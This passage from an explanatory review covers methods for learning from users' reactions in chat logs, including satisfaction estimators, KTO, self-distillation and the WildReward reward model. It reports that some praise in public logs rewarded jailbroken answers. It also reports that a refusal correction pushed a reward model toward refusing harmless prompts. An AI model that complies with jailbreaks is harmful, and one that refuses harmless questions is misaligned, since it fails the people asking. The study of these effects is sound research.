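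The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the assistant's last answer so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse, leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. Annotators checked the rewrites, and the researchers kept only those that had changed the satisfaction label. This gave them 543 new examples from MultiWOZ, 524 of them with a dissatisfied user.

| Estimator | Correct on original answers | Correct on rewritten answers |
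|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on labelled conversations | 95.3% | 3.5% |
| ASAP, fine-tuned on labelled conversations | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr, given a few examples | 73.8% | 89.0% |
| Mistral, given a few examples | 80.1% | 82.3% |

BERT's results are exactly what a program would get by labeling every user satisfied. Repeating the dissatisfied examples in the training data helped only a little, and BERT reached at most 12.3% on the rewritten answers. Zephyr and Mistral, two small language models not fine-tuned for the task, were far better at detecting when an answer had become bad. This may have been easier than usual, because GPT-4 deliberately made the rewritten answers bad and may have made their failures obvious.

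Abolghasemi and colleagues tested whether estimators respond to the quality of the answer. One could instead test how much they rely on politeness by keeping the answer the same and adding or deleting a thank-you. In the invented bread conversation, deleting "great, thanks" would lower the SPUR score from 21 to 7, even though the answer would be just as wrong. Some drop is reasonable, since thanks are some evidence of satisfaction, but a developer who wants to train on the scores should know how large it is.

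### Comparing estimates with users' own ratings

The most direct check is to ask users how satisfied they were with each answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (PersTurnBench) with 115 Chinese participants, many of them students, who used an assistant to plan meals, gifts, travel and learning. After each conversation, participants rated every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers compared several ways of estimating satisfaction on 6,474 answers from 90 of the participants.

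| Estimator | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for finding dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style list of signs | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Language model without a list or examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Best general scoring guide | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The user's rating of a similar earlier answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines how many of the dissatisfied turns an estimator finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and a perfect score is 1. The estimator with memory received a summary of how the user had rated answers in other kinds of tasks, including what separated a 3 from a 4. The researchers also adjusted the scores it gave to match how generously that user normally rated.

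Reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier answer, without judging the new one, gave almost as high a correlation. Much of the estimators' predictive ability probably came from picking up how strict each user was. Even the correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, and 0.13 accounts for less than 2%.

The low SPUR-style result is weak evidence against Microsoft's version. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Their SPUR-style estimator could only label a turn satisfied or dissatisfied. They converted these labels to a 4 or a 3, which limits how closely the estimates can follow a five-point rating. The estimator identified dissatisfied turns better than the others that had no information about the user.

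The estimator with memory and the general language model judges received the earlier conversation, the request and the answer, but not the user's next message, so they had to predict satisfaction before the user reacted. The prompt for the SPUR-style estimator contained "the conversation", but Wang and colleagues don't specify whether this included the next message. The estimators in *CAUSE* also made their predictions before the user replied, whereas SPUR and WildFeedback depend on what users write afterwards.

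An estimator that scores an answer before the user replies can't mistake politeness or sarcasm for praise, but it has to judge the answer itself and guess what this user wants. Reading the reply gives it real information but also lets it make those mistakes. The correlations of 0.13 and 0.36 therefore don't measure how reliable thanks or complaints are. Developers could measure that by running the same estimator on each rated answer, first without the user's reply and then with it, and checking how much closer the second score is to the user's own rating.

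## Public chat logs: a dispute over whether users' reactions can teach a model

Even if a program reads users' reactions correctly, those reactions may not be useful for training. In 2024, two research groups reported that ordinary reactions could improve a model. One group used reactions from people playing a game with the model, and the other used reactions in public chat logs. The claim about chat logs started a dispute that continued into late 2026.

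### A game in which reactions taught a model

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to play a guessing game with IDEFICS2-8B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. The player and the model had the same ten abstract shapes, in different orders. Only the player knew which three to five were the targets, and the player had to describe them so that the model would select exactly those. One person might call a shape a bat and another a lowercase w, so the model often chose wrongly. Players responded to its selections with messages like "good", "try again" or "deselect the last one".

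After each round of games, the researchers gave the transcripts to the original version of the playing model and asked whether the human player had reacted positively or negatively to each move. In the most successful setup, they trained the playing model only on the moves labeled positive. Apart from 25 games between people, which they used for initial training, they gave the model no information about which moves were right.

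Over six rounds of about 330 games each, the model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%. To check whether players had become better at describing shapes, the researchers brought the starting version back for the last round. It succeeded in 33% of its games, so the players' practice explains very little of the improvement.

The model could read reactions well even while it was bad at the game. When it labelled a move positive, annotators judged that the player had been dissatisfied in fewer than one case in ten. Versions that learned from negative labels as well as positive ones did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a rejected move gives little information about which of the many other moves would have been right.

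The narrow task helped in several ways. Players knew the right answer and could check each move immediately, so they were unlikely to praise a mistake the way the woman in the bread example did. They had only one goal, so their next message was nearly always about the last move, whereas in an ordinary chat it might be a new request. The model practised the same skill in every game, so a few thousand moves made a large difference. The researchers could also check which shapes the model had selected, so they didn't need the players' reactions to measure success.

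The improvement didn't extend beyond the game, however. Chen and colleagues expect that the model even lost some of its other abilities.

### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for the same kind of signal in open-ended chats. They sorted users' reactions into five categories, one positive and four negative. One of the researchers then took 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, left out those that were offensive or not in English, and labelled the remaining 223 by hand. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

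| Category | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Thanks the model or confirms that the answer was good | 9 |
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains it or how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only says that the answer is wrong | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |

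The researchers call requests for clarification the mildest negative category because the answer was usually on the right track. These requests are also the hardest to tell apart from refinement, for example when a user asks for code after a general explanation.

To find feedback automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, whole conversations and a description of the five categories. Mixtral had to quote the user's feedback and name its category. A script threw out any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages.

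Mixtral flagged 134 cases in the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were correct, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that were right) was 43%. Its recall (the share of real cases that it found) was 58%. It assigned the right category in 38 cases and never labelled praise as a complaint or the reverse.

Some of Mixtral's errors were debatable. In one conversation, the model explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question. Giving Mixtral categories helped a great deal. When the researchers asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the hand labels. Many were the user's original request, which can't be a reaction to the model's response.

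Across the whole collection, the method found 173,859 cases of feedback in 115,312 conversations, about 15 negative for each positive one. The researchers used 8,448 of the praised answers to fine-tune three small models that had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote them, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 69% to 81.5% of cases.

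Most of that improvement probably didn't come from the praise. An untrained model can learn a lot from any collection of reasonable chat answers, whatever users thought of them. When the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained version 75% of the time, compared with 78% after training on praised answers. Two reward models also favoured the praised answers, by four and six points. The advantage was consistent but small, and no person compared the two versions.

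### Training on single labels with KTO

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then added answers that users had called wrong. These answers didn't come in pairs, so they used KTO. It compares the implied reward r, which shows how much more likely training has made an answer, with a baseline z, which estimates how far the model has moved in general. It then gives the answer a value:

- for a good answer: λ_good × σ(β × (r − z))
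- for a bad answer: λ_bad × σ(β × (z − r)).

Training maximizes these values. The two λs weight good and bad answers, and β sets how sharply the value responds to a change in r. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in an ordinary reward model, steepest where r equals z and flatter on both sides. When β × (r − z) is 4 or −4, the curve is about a fourteenth as steep as in the middle, so the answer has little influence on training.

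KTO can limit the damage from some wrong labels. If a user praises nonsense that the model is already very unlikely to write, the praise has little effect on training. KTO gives no such protection when the wrong answer is plausible. If a user sincerely thanks the model for a wrong oven temperature, that answer would influence training as much as a right one.

Using KTO to train on the complaints as well raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its untrained version by one to four points, depending on the judge. But in Chen and colleagues' game, KTO did worse than training on the positive moves alone, and one version began to produce commands that the game didn't accept.

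### How often a program misses feedback

Liu and colleagues used the same five categories but checked them more thoroughly. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently, and they measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

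A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category. People can therefore apply the categories fairly consistently.

Detecting feedback automatically was much harder. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a new prompt with examples. It found 69% of known cases of feedback when shown short extracts that each ended with one, but only 36% when it had to label every message in full conversations. The 2024 prompt did worse, at 27%.

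The detector's exact error rates are uncertain because the detailed results for full conversations are inconsistent. The yes-or-no results imply that about two thirds of the messages contained feedback, while the results of the three-way test (positive, negative or no feedback) imply about a quarter. The detector looks poor either way. If two thirds is right, labelling every message as feedback would have been correct more often than the detector was. In the three-way test, only 30% of the detector's negative labels were correct.

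### Praise for jailbroken answers

Even a perfect detector would have collected some feedback that teaches harmful behavior. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people test and compare chatbots, and some of them try to jailbreak the models, or get answers that safety training should prevent. Liu and colleagues read requests that had led to praise and found that many in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreak attempts. The users praised the model for complying and encouraged it to continue.

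Liu and colleagues had noticed the problem after sampling 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each collection. A program that scores text for toxicity rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, these requests were also the least specific and scored lowest for overall quality. In WildChat, where people mostly brought everyday tasks, they scored slightly higher than average. The researchers didn't count the jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the praise came from them.

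Unlike in cases of politeness or sarcasm, these users really were satisfied, and they got what they asked for. A positive label describes their reaction correctly, but training on it will make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Reading users' feelings more accurately wouldn't solve this, so the developer has to judge separately whether the model should have answered.

Refusals do not appear to be a major source of complaints. The researchers found them in fewer than 3% of answers, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints.

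### Using the content of a complaint

Because of the problems with praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. A "negative" label records that an answer failed, while the complaint itself may explain why. To test whether this extra information helps, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each question that had led to a complaint. It wrote one from the question alone and the other from the question, the failed answer and the complaint.

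They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on new answers to randomly chosen questions, and used KTO to train them on users' original praise and complaints. GPT-4 scored the resulting models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short tasks written by people. WildBench has real users' questions, which are about five times as long and usually more complicated. WildBench also uses a different scale, on which scores can be negative.

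| Training data from WildChat | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, questions with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

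The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because the questions are alike, the same model wrote the answers, and only the use of the complaint differs. Using the complaint improved both Vicuna and Mistral on MT-Bench, the easier test, but made both worse on WildBench, the harder one. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it improved Vicuna on MT-Bench, made almost no difference to Mistral there, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

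Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions usually spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely. The vegan pasta problem would have the same effect, since these training examples, like WildFeedback's, leave out the complaint.

KTO did poorly here, but the comparison isn't quite fair because KTO had only the old models' answers to learn from, while the other methods imitated new answers from a stronger model. The table shows that a stronger model's answers are better training material than labels on old answers, but it doesn't show that the labels are worthless.

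Liu and colleagues also had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer. When they gave it only the original question, it preferred the complaint-based answer just 19% of the time on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% on WildChat. That is understandable, since such an answer can look odd without the complaint. But including the complaint raised the figures only to 48% and 44%.

### The reply: judges that miss the correction

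Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that complaints do help, but that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. In two experiments, they had models revise a flawed answer, once with a user's complaint and once without it. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

In the first experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly what was wrong. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each one in four ways. For example, it might swap a cause with its effect, or remove the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint explaining how to fix the error. The second experiment used 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

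Another language model checked whether each revision had solved the problem.

| Revisions that solved the problem | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test on planted errors, even a complaint of just "wrong" or "nope" raised the success rate by about three points for the larger model and ten for the smaller one.

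The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better overall. On the real data, it chose the revision written without the complaint more often than the one written with it, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller. The rest were ties.

Sometimes both revisions solved the problem, and the judge could reasonably prefer either. So the researchers looked only at cases in which the complaint-based revision had solved it and the other hadn't. With real complaints, the judge chose the successful revision in 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 for the smaller. With planted errors, it did so in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller.

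Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models have trouble judging corrections they couldn't make themselves. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix without a complaint, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed a complaint to fix. If they are right, model judges are worst at recognising the value of a complaint in the cases where it helps most.

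Judges also seem to miss errors when answers differ in style. When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the answer without it at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without a complaint changed tone and formatting more and content less. A judge may therefore prefer the smoother text even though the error remains.

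### Problems with the reply

The experiment with planted errors is good evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model repair an answer. A person checked 94 of the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had worked and agreed closely with them (κ = 0.81). But the simulated users always identified a real error and explained how to fix it, and real users often do neither.

With real complaints, there was no planted error to look for, so the automatic check tested whether the revision had addressed the complaint. This favours revisions written with access to the complaint, whether or not the complaint was justified. Suppose the assistant in the bread example had correctly answered 220°C and the woman had insisted on a lower temperature. A revision that changed the answer to her temperature would count as a success, and a judge that preferred the correct answer would count as mistaken.

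The automatic check was also unreliable on real data. On 63 examples, its agreement with a human annotator was only κ = 0.24. If both accepted about 60% of revisions, roughly the average of the four rates in the experiment, they would agree 52% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 64% of cases.

Random errors of this kind would normally make the difference between the two kinds of revision look smaller, so they can't easily explain why complaints seemed to help, though a tendency to approve any revision that echoes the complaint could. Random errors are a bigger problem for the figures of 34% and 54%, because those figures cover only cases in which the check passed one revision and failed the other, and these include many of the check's mistakes. The judge may have been right in some of the cases counted against it. The researchers didn't have people choose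 between the revisions because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and specialised for annotators to compare reliably.

The reply also leaves out many of the complaints a developer would find in a log. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to remove complaints that concerned only one user's wishes, which left 47.9% of them. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions. Liu and colleagues didn't filter out such complaints. If half of the complaints in their data were also personal, their models may have learned many preferences that didn't apply to other users, which could explain part of the models' worse results on WildBench.

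The two groups also tested different things. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions. In their reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at revising an answer after its user had complained. They expect their findings to hold for training but didn't train any models. Both groups could be right, because a complaint may help fix the answer it refers to without teaching the model to answer other people better. Training models on filtered complaints and testing them on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that has to run, would avoid the problem of biased judges.

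### Learning from the words of a follow-up

Liu and colleagues used complaints to generate new answers, then trained on those answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on users' reactions without generating new answers from them or labeling them as positive or negative. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model can often give a better answer once it has the user's next message. Training moves the answers the model gives without that message toward those it would give with it.

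Call the conversation so far x, the answer y and the user's next message o. The model calculates the probability of each word of its answer twice, first with only the conversation and then with the next message added to the prompt as guidance. (Models work with tokens, which may be parts of words or punctuation marks.) The difference between the logarithms gives each word a score:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i).

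Here π is the probability that the model assigns, y_i is the word in position i, and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowers the probability of the comma from 0.50 to 0.02. "YES" then scores about +0.1 and the comma about −3.2. The model learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest, whereas a negative label would have penalized both.

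The full objective compares every word that the model could have written at each position:

loss = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training reduces it by moving the probabilities computed without the next message toward those computed with it, which are held fixed during each step. The researchers used an approximation that needs less computation because it is based only on the words that actually appeared in the answer.

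Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method increases the user's hidden reward, r(x, y). They assume that users tend to send messages that go with rewarding exchanges and that the model updates on those messages by Bayes' rule. The average score for a whole answer is then r(x, y) minus a normalising term. But Bayes' rule favours whatever answer best explains the next message. A complaint about length is most likely after a long answer, so a model that strictly followed the rule would make long answers more probable. The method seems to work because the prompt presents the message as guidance and not as a clue to what the model said. They call their assumptions idealized, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

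They trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. They then trained Qwen3-8B again on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, general instructions | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
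| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but became slightly worse at maths and coding. All four models improved on IFEval, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. IFEval uses a program to check whether each answer followed its instructions, so a judge's taste in style can't affect the result.

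Copying the old answers can't explain these results. Older OpenAI models wrote those answers, and training Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9. But the researchers didn't train a model on follow-ups from unrelated conversations, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on what users wrote. They did check the scores for some unrelated follow-ups, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, and found them close to zero.

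Self-distillation can still teach a model the wrong thing. In the vegan pasta example, training on the user's later message would make cheese less likely in everyone's recipes. A user who mistakenly thanks the model for a wrong answer would probably reinforce that answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish ordinary feedback from a user's attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behaviour, so it doesn't protect against users who praise successful jailbreaks.

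One way to handle personal preferences is to tell the model about the user who holds them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, for example that the user likes numbers and evidence. When a user's follow-up contains feedback, the model uses it to rewrite its earlier answer. The rewrite and the original become a preference pair for DPO, with the user's description in the prompt. In principle, this lets the model learn that a particular user wants vegan recipes without applying that preference to everyone.

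Like Liu and colleagues, they compared training on rewrites based on follow-ups with training on new answers written from scratch, but this time the follow-ups helped. OpenAI's o3 judged answers to real WildChat questions, using each user's earlier conversations to decide which answer that user would prefer. The small Llama model they started with beat the original ChatGPT answers 32.5% of the time. Training it on answers written from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training it on rewrites raised it to 52.0%, so more than two thirds of the improvement was possible without users' follow-ups. On two standard tests that ignore individual preferences, using follow-ups added only about one point or less.

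Ten people also compared answers and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the model trained on answers written from scratch, so their judgments don't show how much the follow-ups contributed.

The training data also paired users' follow-ups with answers those users had never seen. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but had Llama write new answers for the assistant. Someone who complained that ChatGPT's answer was too short may now appear to be complaining about a long one. The follow-ups might have helped more if they had matched the answers.

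A second version of RLHI needs no follow-up from the user. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's description picks the best and worst as a preference pair. Including the description increased the win rate for matching users' preferences from 52.7% to 61.0%.

The gains from training on rewrites also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. With the filter, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the WildChat questions and 17.7 on the standard tests. Without it, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3. Users' reactions guided the rewrites, but the reward models' scores helped determine which ones were used for training, so the trained model also learned the reward models' preferences.

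## WildReward: a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages

A developer who uses a reward model to filter rewritten answers still needs data to train it, usually preference pairs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages from WildChat, without any pairs.

### Sorting messages into five levels

Peng and colleagues kept English and Chinese conversations, then removed very short questions and answers and requests that needed images, web searches or outside documents. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, read each follow-up message along with the request and answer before it, and assign it one of five levels.

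| Level | Example of a follow-up | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | none |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The labeller, gpt-oss-120b, had instructions to choose neutral unless the user's words gave strong evidence of an opinion. But if a message was unclear, it could instead judge the quality of the answer, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as explicit rejection. Such a label reflects the model's assessment, which the user may not have shared.

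Praise was scarce, so Peng and colleagues also relabelled some neutral messages as positive. They did this when the user had reacted positively within two turns of the neutral message and the two messages were similar in meaning. The new label was correct in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. Relabelling added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%.

Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples. The 29% increase implies that about 55,000 of these, or three in ten, were positive. In an earlier count of 10,000 follow-ups, only about one reaction in 18 was positive. Many of the positive labels therefore probably come from the exception for unclear messages or from the relabelling, rather than from users expressing approval of the answer being labelled.

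### Turning four levels into a score

The four remaining levels have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Nobody can say whether the step from a rejection to a correction is as large as the step from interest to thanks. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which breaks the label into a series of yes-or-no questions. For a conversation and answer x with label y, the reward model estimates the probability that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its loss is

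loss = −Σ_k [ 1(y > k) × log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3.

The term 1(y > k) equals 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. After training, the score for an answer is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x).

Suppose the model gives the bread answer, "180°C", probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 2.7, between a correction (2) and positive engagement (3). The woman's "great, thanks" is a 4, so the correct answer to all three questions is yes, and the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about 2.2. Most of the loss comes from the last term, so training mainly raises the probability of explicit satisfaction. If she had written "that's the setting for a fan oven", the label would have been 2 and the loss about 1.2.

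The training loss makes no assumption about the distances between levels, but the score does, because it adds one point for each step.

### Where WildReward leads and where it trails

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of WildReward from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared both with eight conventional reward models on tests where a reward model must pick the better answer.

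*RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, trick questions, reasoning and safety. PPE has one part based on people's preferences and another based on answers that can be checked for correctness, and JudgeBench uses difficult pairs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from pairs in which one answer is wrong or inappropriate, with each answer written in short, detailed and formatted versions. The better answer has the more impressive style in the "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the "normal" ones, and the worse answer has the more impressive style in the "hard" ones.

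The last column of the table shows a model that Peng and colleagues left out, although they cite the work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) trained it from the same Qwen3 8B model as WildReward, but on 26 million preference pairs, about 140 times as many examples.

| Accuracy (%) | WildReward 8B | Best of the eight conventional models | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
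| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | 70.1 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 |

WildReward beat all eight on the hard comparisons and on correctness. Its accuracy fell by 14 points between the easy and hard comparisons, compared with 38 for the strongest 70-billion-parameter model, so style affected its accuracy less. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. WildReward trailed on the other five tests, including the one based on people's preferences, where a model trained on users' reactions might have been expected to do well. Its largest deficit was on RewardBench, but the Skywork team found that gains among the top scores on that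 test often don't carry over to other tests.

The newer Skywork model did better than WildReward on all seven tests, although it was barely ahead on the hard comparisons. The amount of data doesn't fully explain its lead, because an early version, based on a Llama model of the same size and trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, had already beaten the best previous open reward model on average. However, people had to check some of those pairs with search engines and other tools, whereas WildReward's labels needed no annotators.

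Given training sets of equal size, versions of WildReward trained on ten times as many users did better. The gap between its scores for two answers was a good guide to how likely it was to be right. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the comparisons with the largest gaps, accuracy on the normal RM-Bench pairs rose to 87%. WildReward was also much better than conventional models at telling liked from disliked answers in 948 held-out conversations, but this is weaker evidence because most of the test's labels came from the same process that labelled its training data.

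WildReward was then used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers that WildReward scored highest and lowest became a pair for DPO. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with these pairs, and to 60.4 with pairs chosen by ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. None of the six benchmarks tested whether the trained model still refused harmful requests.

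### Complaints about justified refusals

Peng and colleagues read a sample of 200 labelled messages and noticed users complaining after a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. Such complaints are sincere but make bad training labels.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to check whether each answer with a negative label was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They corrected the labels of the roughly 572 justified refusals this identified, or 0.3% of the data. To measure the effect, they retrained the smaller version of WildReward without this step, without the relabelling of neutral messages, and without either.

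RM-Bench has two sets of safety prompts. The first has 284 harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, for which the reward model should prefer a refusal. The second has 157 prompts that only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, for which the model should prefer a helpful answer.

| Accuracy (%), normal comparisons | Both steps | No refusal correction | No relabelling of neutral messages | Neither |
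|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90.4 | 28.5 | 68.3 | 39.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 72.0 | 97.0 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Chat | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Maths | 75.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Code | 65.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |

Correcting the refusals raised accuracy on harmful prompts from 28.5% to 90.4%. Accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. Accuracy in the other three categories hardly changed.

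A reward model that always ranked an answer above a refusal would score 0% on the harmful prompts and 100% on the harmless ones, and the uncorrected version came close to this. The corrected version ranks the refusal first much more often, including on 28% of the harmless prompts, so an assistant trained on its scores might learn to refuse harmless questions.

Part of the improvement comes from this stronger preference for refusing. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that the difference between the scores for refusing and answering follows a bell curve of the same width for both sets of prompts. Adding a fixed bonus to every refusal, until the uncorrected version made as many mistakes on harmless prompts as the corrected one, would have raised its accuracy on harmful prompts to about 77%. Only the last 13 points or so would then come from being better at telling harmful requests from harmless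 ones.

The correction gained 62 points on harmful prompts and lost 25 on harmless prompts that sound alarming, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common each kind is. If helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad, the correction does more harm than good once the alarming but harmless prompts outnumber the harmful ones by more than about 2.5 to 1. A developer who considers helping with a bomb far worse than refusing unnecessarily would accept a much higher ratio.

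This small number of labels could have such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues, who labelled public chat logs by hand, also sampled answers from WildChat and found that fewer than 1% were refusals. If that held for WildReward's training data, it contained at most about 1,860 refusals, and the 572 made up at least 30% of them. Refusals may have been more common among answers that drew complaints.

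The paper doesn't make entirely clear what changed in the experiment. Peng and colleagues write that they excluded the corresponding data, but also that skipping the refusal correction leaves valid refusals with negative labels. The uncorrected version may therefore have been trained on 572 wrong labels, or may just have lacked 572 right ones. Oddly, relabelling neutral messages raised accuracy on harmful prompts by 22 points with the refusal correction and lowered it by 11 without it. Each version has only one result, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs, although a change of 62 points is unlikely to be.

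The correction also misses harmful answers that users praised, like the jailbroken answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because it only checks refusals that users complained about. Rewarding harmful answers favours answering over refusing, just as penalising justified refusals does.

### Which errors change the ranking

Many labels in a chat log are wrong, and most do far less damage than these. The difference lies in how the errors are distributed. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, a the probability that a right answer gets a negative label, and b the probability that a wrong one gets a positive label. Counting a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0, the average label is

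m = (1 − a) × q + b × (1 − q) = b + (1 − a − b) × q.

If a and b are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1, m rises with q, so the better answer still has the higher average. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. An answer that is right 90% of the time then averages 0.64, and one that is right 50% of the time averages 0.40. The errors shrink the gap between the two answers from 0.40 to 0.24.

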